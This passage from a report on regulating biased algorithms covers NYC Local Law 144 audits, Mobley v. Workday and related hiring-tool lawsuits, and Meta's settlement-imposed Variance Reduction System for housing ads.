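| 50 women, none of whom advanced | 50 of 100 | 45 of 150 | 0.60 |
| 50 women, all of whom advanced | 50 of 100 | 95 of 150 | 1.27 |

The last two rows are extreme, but the second row is quite plausible and already crosses the threshold. In the last row, women become the most selected group and men have an impact ratio of 0.79.

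When Gerchick and colleagues applied their limits to the real audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. The figure falls to 28 per cent if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. Both percentages measure how many of the apparently acceptable ratios could be below 0.8 because of the missing data, not how many tools breach the four-fifths rule.

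A small change to the rules would narrow the range. The employer knows which of the 50 applicants advanced even if it does not know their sex, and Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report the number. If the audit in the example stated that 20 of the 50 had advanced, a reader could rule out the last two rows, though not the second. Estimating race or sex statistically would be another remedy, but the city forbids auditors to do so.

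An employer with too little data from real use may rely on "test data" instead, and the city has set no standard for it. Auditors used test data in 16 per cent of the reports. One generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Results from such data don't show how the tool treats real applicants. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green.

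### How pooled data hides bias in particular jobs

Even complete data can mislead if the auditor pools applicants who should be analyzed separately. The city lets employers share one audit of the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. Each employer must have contributed its own data or be using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools sold by HireVue contained some identical results, apparently from the same analyses.

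Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants from two groups for two jobs:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, for B |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, for A |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool has an adverse impact in each job, but the two disparities cancel out when the auditor combines them. Group A's advantage in warehouse hiring does not help a member of group A who wants to work in finance.

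*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the hiring vendor pymetrics, obtained for independent research. The data covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommends some applicants, and employers typically reject the rest.

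Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratios are 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, both well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the several hundred positions tested. They found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. Those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants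 and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. (The summary by Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives these as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.) If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the group recommended most often, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

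The disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model and the games contain no obvious reference to race. The researchers do not yet know why, according to Stanford Report (2026).

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, June 2026) presented the study as a case of tools that pass audits and still discriminate. That is roughly right, but the study did not examine any Local Law 144 audits, its data ends before the city began to enforce the law, and it covers only one vendor, which uses an unusual kind of test. Adverse impact can start an investigation but does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law, and Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

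The study is still strong evidence against pooling, because the city's example of an audit merges applicants from several employers without separating them by job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating impact ratios for each position, as federal guidelines already do. Some positions have too few applicants to support any finding, so an auditor would sometimes have to combine similar jobs and explain why.

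The same data also show that the tools tend to reject the same people repeatedly, a problem that separate ratios would not reveal. Among applicants who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4 per cent received none. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models keep assessing the same results. In a simulation, applicants needed to apply to about 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An audit that compares groups cannot detect this pattern, because the rejected individuals may come from every group.

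### The case for publishing imperfect audits

Before Local Law 144, an outsider who wanted figures like these generally needed a vendor's cooperation, as Bommasani and colleagues did. The law produced the first public collection of audits that employers had to commission, and most of what researchers know about the audits' faults comes from reading them. It also created paid work for auditors and a place to try out methods. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations. At least one employer changed its behaviour. It told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York.

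Another argument is that human recruiters may be worse than the tools. A commenter on the DCWP rules wrote that recruiters glance at a CV for ten seconds, decide on instinct and leave no record that anyone could audit. Some evidence supports the concern about human bias. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. Some of those companies probably used software, so the figure can't be attributed to human prejudice alone. As with transparency, the comparison could equally justify stricter checks on human recruiters.

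The law's supporters also expected, optimistically, that transparency would lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and so push the market towards fairer ones. Wright and colleagues' students often failed to find the documents in half an hour, and none of the reports they found explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even with clearer reports, someone who needs a job is unlikely to turn one down because of an impact ratio of 0.78.

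Gerchick and colleagues therefore propose that employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep all audits, old and new, in one public place. This would make audits easy to find and stop employers from overwriting old ones. Null compliance would remain a problem unless employers also had to register the tools they considered exempt and explain why.

### Enforcement and penalties

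In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out such audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

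The department relied mainly on complaints and received extremely few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain when they do not know that a tool has assessed them or whether the law covers it.

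The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had taken its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists could not include an employer that used a covered tool but published no audit.

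The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve the handling of complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and seek technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

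It is unclear whether the city has fined any employer under the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found enforcement actions to be "rare", which suggests there had been some, but they mention no fine. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's review as the main development under the law.

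The department may now become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. The firm advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the department uses subpoenas to enforce Local Law 144, it could demand the weights that employers give to their tools' scores and find out which of the silent employers the law covers.

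## Mobley v. Workday: who answers for a hiring tool's rejections

The older discrimination laws that Local Law 144 leaves in place cover hiring software, and a rejected applicant can sue under them without waiting for a city agency to act. The leading attempt is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. The plaintiffs are suing Workday, which supplied the software, rather than the employers that rejected them.

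### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment platform Workday provides to employers, and been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, was much like the contract work he already did there. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggested to him that no human had read it.

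Mobley claimed discrimination based on race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Under the case law, knowing about a disparity does not amount to intending it. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. These concern neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent.

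### A vendor as the employers' agent

The federal discrimination statutes bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Other courts had held outside firms liable as agents when an employer delegated one of its traditional functions to them. In one case, a benefits administrator was liable for using mortality tables that gave women lower pensions. Rejecting applicants is also a traditional function of employers, and Lin saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating to software from delegating to a person.

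At the hearing, the judge had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers that do not know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. This is a legal version of the traceability problem, and agency liability solves it by making the company that knows how the tool works answerable, much as the CJEU did with SCHUFA.

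Most software vendors would still not be liable under this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards those over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet has no part in the decision. Workday allegedly takes part because its tools recommend some candidates and reject others. The distinction is clear at the extremes but harder to apply to a tool that each employer configures. Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not find that Workday had acted as anyone's agent.

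### How a disparate impact claim works

The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which an employer required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, in 1991. A claim has three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity between groups.
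2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less discriminatory effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

A selection rate below the four-fifths threshold can support the first step, but courts also look at statistical significance and at whether the practice caused the gap. The plaintiff does not have to explain the model. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, Title VII treats the whole process as one practice. The plaintiff still needs data on who applied, what scores they got and what happened to them.

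At the second step, opacity can hurt the defendant, which has to justify a score it may not understand. The defendant can justify the score without examining the model if a study shows that high scorers do better at the job. Opacity hurts the plaintiff most at the third step, because it is hard to design a better version of a model one cannot examine.

In age claims, by contrast, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) lets the employer defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that this defence does not require the employer to consider less discriminatory alternatives. The age claim in Mobley's case, which is the most advanced part and has the most plaintiffs, therefore lacks the third step.

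### From one plaintiff to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). People must opt in to this kind of group claim, called a "collective", and the standard for preliminary approval is low. Workday had objected that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

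The order describes a tool called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this was not a recommendation. Lin thought a "low" label could well count as denying a recommendation. An applicant belongs to the collective if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the system rejected the applicant automatically. The weight the employer gave the label does not matter. Local Law 144, by contrast, can exempt a tool that supplies half of an applicant's score.

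Workday also argued that its tools might affect older applicants differently at different employers. Lin replied that a common policy can have an unlawful net effect even if some units show none. This helps plaintiffs bring a joint claim, but a net figure can also hide disparities, as it did in the pymetrics data. (Mobley alleges that Workday's system also incorporated pymetrics assessments. Workday says the feature concerned only connects employers to other companies' tools.)

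In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the argument so weak that she suspects Workday of trying to delay the case. That seems unfair to Workday, because two federal appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, had accepted the argument. Lin nonetheless refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a later appeal could still end the age claim.

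The judge has allowed other claims to proceed too. In June 2026 she held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday's conduct at its California headquarters even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

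### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that customers keep full control, and that its AI compares an applicant's qualifications with those the employer wants and is not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. The claim about training is a good defense against a charge of intentional discrimination but a weak one against a charge of disparate impact, because permitted inputs can act as proxies for these traits. For example, Mobley's CV lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a 1995 graduation year, which can indicate his race and age.

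Workday's stronger arguments are about evidence. On 10 November 2026, it opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. The case now concerns three features. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. If so, "Workday's AI" may not be a single practice that a court can judge all at once.

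Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's unbroken run of rejections, since most applications fail anyway. But anecdotes from people who were rejected everywhere cannot establish whether the tool made rejection more likely. That requires comparing interview rates. Suppose that 12 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones get interviews at employers with the feature off, compared with 12 per cent and 6 per cent at employers with it on. Most older applicants would still report rejection from both kinds of employer, but the wider gap would suggest that the tool hurt older applicants' chances, unless the employers that switched it on already treated them worse.

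### The evidence that discovery can reach

American courts can order each side to disclose relevant evidence before trial, a process known as discovery. Discovery has so far given the plaintiffs less than one might expect, although it ought to be their great advantage over Loomis or a rejected borrower.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had advertised its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the case did not waive the privilege. Judge Lin upheld her decision in June.

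Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a firm that defends employers, calls the ruling a roadmap and advises clients to have lawyers run their bias testing from the start. The advice is sound for defendants but worrying for everyone else, because it lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias without showing anyone the results. But if Workday argued in court that its tests had found no bias, it would risk having to disclose the data behind them. Tests that a company prepares for a regulator probably aren't protected from disclosure.

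Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce applicant data that belongs to its customers. Workday's contracts let it access the data under a court order, but in her view this did not give it the legal control that the discovery rules require. Some customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did get Workday's reports on its own workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

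The plaintiffs' own lawyers are partly to blame for the delay. In January, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted strong signs that they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months (*Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026). They had not subpoenaed any of the employers on a list Workday gave them in October.

The data the plaintiffs eventually obtained contains no ages, and Workday says their expert therefore did not analyse age. Graduation years could be used to estimate age, which Lin suggested in 2025 as a way to find people to notify. A court could also order employers to supply applications, scores and outcomes without names, for use only by the experts in the case. That would be enough for the first step, but not for the third.

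### Many models, equally accurate

Many different models can usually predict an outcome about equally well. Training finds one of them, and a different random starting point, choice of inputs or sample of past employees may lead to another. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas discuss the consequences in *Model Multiplicity* (2022). Two models with the same overall accuracy can make mistakes about different people, so they can also select different numbers of people from each group.

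Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in each group would do the job well. One model relies on unbroken employment and the other on a skills test:

| | Employment model | Skills model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50, of whom 40 suitable | 40, of whom 35 suitable |
| Selected from group B | 30, all suitable | 40, of whom 35 suitable |
| Selected in total | 80, of whom 70 suitable | 80, of whom 70 suitable |
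| Impact ratio for B | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The employer gets 70 suitable candidates with either model. Business necessity may justify some screening, but it is hard to see how it could justify using the employment model instead of the skills model. A plaintiff who knew of the skills model could win at the third step.

A plaintiff is unlikely to know of a less discriminatory model, and an employer cannot easily "refuse" an alternative that nobody has found. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have a duty to search for such alternatives before deploying a model. The developer has the data and can compare candidate models with little extra effort during training.

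Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas examine how far such a search can go in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). One limit follows from arithmetic. If 60 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable and 40 of 100 in group B, a model that selects 50 from each must reject at least 10 suitable people in A and select at least 10 unsuitable people in B, so it can be right about at most 180 of the 200, or 90 per cent. An employer whose model is 80 per cent accurate cannot use this limit to defend unequal selection rates, though the information it has about applicants may limit accuracy further.

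Another limit is statistical. With hindsight, one can almost always build a model that would have discriminated less among last year's applicants, but the improvement may be due to chance and not carry over to next year's. A plaintiff's expert would have to test the alternative on applicants whose data weren't used to find it. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of usefulness is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. And an alternative that serves the business equally well may leave applicants worse off, even those in the disadvantaged group.

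Laufer and colleagues say these results don't excuse companies from searching for less discriminatory models, because they also found methods that need few resources and work well in practice. A court can't reasonably demand the least discriminatory model possible, but it can ask what a company tried and why it stopped. In Workday's case, the privilege that covers the bias tests may also cover the record of that search.

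### Kistler v. Eightfold: the score as a consumer report

A second lawsuit does not require proof of a disparity. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another hiring software vendor, in a California court. They allege that, without telling applicants, Eightfold compiles information about them and scores their likely success in a job from 0 to 5. They argue that the results are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit files and background checks, and under a similar California statute.

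If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's written permission to get the report, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could dispute errors, which the company that produced the report would normally have to investigate within 30 days. For a wilful breach she could claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving that she would have got the job.

The source of the information matters a great deal, because a company that gathers facts about people from many sources and sells assessments of them resembles a credit bureau, while one that only processes an employer's own application forms looks more like a software supplier. Eightfold says that it uses data that candidates share or customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB supported a broad reading of the law for hiring scores, but it later withdrew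 that circular along with its circulars on credit refusals.

A right to see and correct the report would help an applicant whose file listed the wrong employer. It would do little for Mobley, whose complaint is about what the software infers from accurate facts, such as his graduation year.

### The federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, backed Mobley's case at an earlier stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The federal government has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, telling agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and review the regulations behind them. By that autumn the EEOC was closing its disparate impact complaints.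 In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds, and the change to Regulation B followed in July 2026.

According to the order, the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, which pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The worry has some basis, because an employer that fears a lawsuit may find it easier to adjust its hiring numbers than to defend a valid test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of its racial results. A company that chooses between two models partly for their effect on racial groups may face a similar objection.

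But a disparity only begins a claim, and an employer that can justify its practice wins unless a better alternative exists. Defenders of disparate impact add that the doctrine removes barriers that serve no purpose, like Duke Power's diploma requirement. The case for the doctrine is stronger for software, because a model has no intentions and its developer may never have looked at the results. Without disparate impact, Mobley would have had no federal claim left after July 2024.

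An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and the ADEA, but they have lost a public agency that could investigate without relying on a few law firms. Some states have added restrictions. Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and Connecticut has barred them since October from citing AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

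California's Civil Rights Council has gone furthest towards filling the gaps that Mobley's case exposed. Its rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They confirm that discrimination law covers these systems, and that an agent includes anyone who uses one to perform an employer's traditional functions, such as screening applicants. Employers must keep the data from automated decisions for four years. The rules do not require bias testing, but a court may consider whether a defendant tested for bias, how well it did so, what it found and how it responded. A company that withholds its tests as privileged gives up the benefit of that provision.

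### Liability and advance rules

A lawsuit can challenge a harmful tool even if no legislation defines it. Mobley can sue over age and disability, which Local Law 144 leaves out, under statutes that predate machine learning. A court can also award compensation and order a vendor to change its product. The prospect of paying thousands of applicants gives a company more reason to look for a fairer model than do fines that New York City rarely, if ever, imposes.

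Liability works badly, though, when nobody has kept the evidence. Applicants have to know that software scored them, and somebody must have recorded the score, the outcome and the applicant's group. A legislature should impose these routine notice and record-keeping duties in advance, which it can do at modest cost, because a judge cannot recreate the records years later. It can also require companies to test their tools and file the results with a regulator, which makes it much harder for them to claim that the tests were only legal advice.

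Judge Lin will hear both pending motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools put older, Black or disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

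## Meta's housing advertisements: a numerical fairness target set by a settlement

A settlement can set a standard for results without a trial. In June 2022 the US Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a housing discrimination case. The settlement required Meta to bring the audiences of housing advertisements close to a numerical baseline, but not to make its advertising system understandable. Meta had to reduce its disparities to an agreed level, whereas Local Law 144 requires employers to publish theirs.

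### Identical targeting, different audiences

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advertisement, and Facebook's delivery system then picks which of those people see it. The first complaints were about targeting by advertisers. In 2016 ProPublica's reporters bought housing advertisements that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and in March 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, sex or postcode. That month the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of discriminating through its delivery system too. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" of this.

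Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements for *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). In most of their experiments, the advertisements ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, and differed only in their content and the website they linked to.

Facebook tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an advertisement, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so a viewer's region indicated the viewer's race. They ran each housing advertisement again with the regions swapped, because otherwise a local preference for cheap houses could have been mistaken for a racial difference.

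The audiences for the job advertisements differed more by race and sex than those for the housing advertisements. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. The housing advertisements were for renting or buying, and for run-down or luxury homes. Their audiences ranged from 51 to 72 per cent Black and differed little by sex. Ali and colleagues accept that these few advertisements cannot show how Facebook delivers housing advertisements in general.

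Much of the gap comes from the auction that Facebook holds each time it has space to fill. The advertisement with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software assesses an advertisement before anyone has reacted to it by making pictures 98 per cent transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. The advertisements targeted all American adults. Those with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests reached an audience about 60 per cent male, compared with 45 per cent for stereotypically female interests. Viewers could not have caused that difference, so the software had very likely classified the pictures.

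### How the Variance Reduction System works

The Justice Department took over HUD's case and sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing. It filed the *Settlement Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022) the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also promised to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The parties agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. Without that agreement, the settlement would have lapsed.

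For each housing advertisement, VRS works roughly as follows:

1. Meta finds the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on its platforms in the past 30 days. It weights these users by how many advertisements they saw, and measures a sample of them.
2. Once the advertisement has run for a while, Meta counts how its impressions (single displays on a screen) divide by sex and estimated race.
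3. It adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, to stop anyone from working out facts about individuals.
4. It compares the two distributions and calculates the gap, which the settlement calls variance.
5. A learned model then raises or lowers the advertisement's bid for particular users to shrink the gap. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex.

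Meta repeats the measurement and adjustment throughout the campaign. The advertiser never learns how VRS changed its bids. The remedy is therefore also an opaque model, and compliance with the settlement depends only on its results.

Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of eligible impressions and its share of the advertisement's impressions. Suppose a landlord's advertisement has had 2,000 impressions:

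| | Share of eligible impressions | Share of this advertisement's impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Black | 20% | 32% | 12 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 14% | 1 |
| Other | 5% | 4% | 1 |

The differences add up to 24, so the variance is 12 per cent. To match the baseline, Meta would have had to show 240 of the 2,000 impressions to members of other groups. If VRS brings the shares to 56, 25, 14 and 5 per cent, the variance falls to 5 per cent. This measure is close to statistical parity, because it does not adjust for whether the groups are equally interested in the flat.

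Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places. Take a surname whose bearers are 60 per cent white and 40 per cent Black, and a district where a Black American is twice as likely to live as a white American. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is

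(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.8/1.4 = 57 per cent

Meta assigns a race when its probability exceeds 50 per cent, so it would count this person as Black, although 43 of every 100 such people are white. If no race exceeds 50 per cent for a person, Meta leaves them out of the racial calculation.

### Targets and results

The parties did not require every advertisement to have a low variance. They agreed on coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance must be at or below 10 per cent and at or below 5 per cent. The targets rose in three steps, in April, August and December 2023, and then stayed level. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the first and last targets compare with the results as follows:

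| | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets were slightly lower for the wider set of advertisements with at least 300 impressions, and advertisements with fewer impressions had no target. The results come from the consulting firm Guidehouse, which reviewed Meta's compliance every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covers the first period, and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers the later one. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, as Google did with DeepMind's panel, but the Justice Department could reject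 Meta's choice. If Meta missed the targets in two consecutive periods, the department could start a dispute procedure that could go to a judge.

Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's to the decimal point, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals for each advertisement that Meta had supplied, which limits what the match proves. Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it tested the earlier steps on invented records. In those tests, the noise made the measured variance of one imaginary advertisement range from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent over 30 runs with identical underlying data. On average the noise increased variance, which made Meta's results look worse.

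The way Meta estimates race matters more. In its 2023 report, Guidehouse calculated without any noise that 96 per cent of the invented advertisements had a racial variance of at most 10 per cent when a race was assigned at Meta's probability threshold of 50 per cent. At a threshold of 60 per cent, the share fell to 59.5 per cent. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold because it is common practice in finance. These percentages do not carry over to real advertisements, but a setting that can move the result by 36 points deserves attention when Meta exceeded the target by 4.5 points in 2024.

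### Tests from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS by buying pairs of identical advertisements for such things as a hair product, golf and university courses. They labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement to switch VRS on. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10 per cent without VRS and below 10 per cent with it. Variance by sex was below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs even without VRS.

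Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements with VRS on. Those advertisements are close to the estimated baseline partly because it is their own average. But a separate estimate, based on how many people on the researchers' lists Meta had matched to accounts, gave nearly the same racial split, so the result probably holds.

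The baseline can itself be skewed. Imana and colleagues uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta found accounts for more of the white voters, so the matched audience was about 43 per cent Black. Without VRS, the hair product advertisement went to an audience that was 60 to 65 per cent Black, and with VRS to one that was 43 to 44 per cent Black. VRS had reproduced an imbalance that the advertiser neither chose nor knew about. Similarly, a landlord who uploads a list of mostly white past customers gives VRS a mostly white baseline.

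There may be no neutral baseline for judging whether an advertisement's audience is skewed. In the 2019 housing experiment, a generic advertisement that linked to Google reached an audience that was roughly 72 per cent Black, the figure at the top of the range, though the list held equal numbers of Black and white voters. The housing advertisement with a 51 per cent Black audience was therefore almost perfectly balanced relative to the list, but about 20 points below the generic advertisement.

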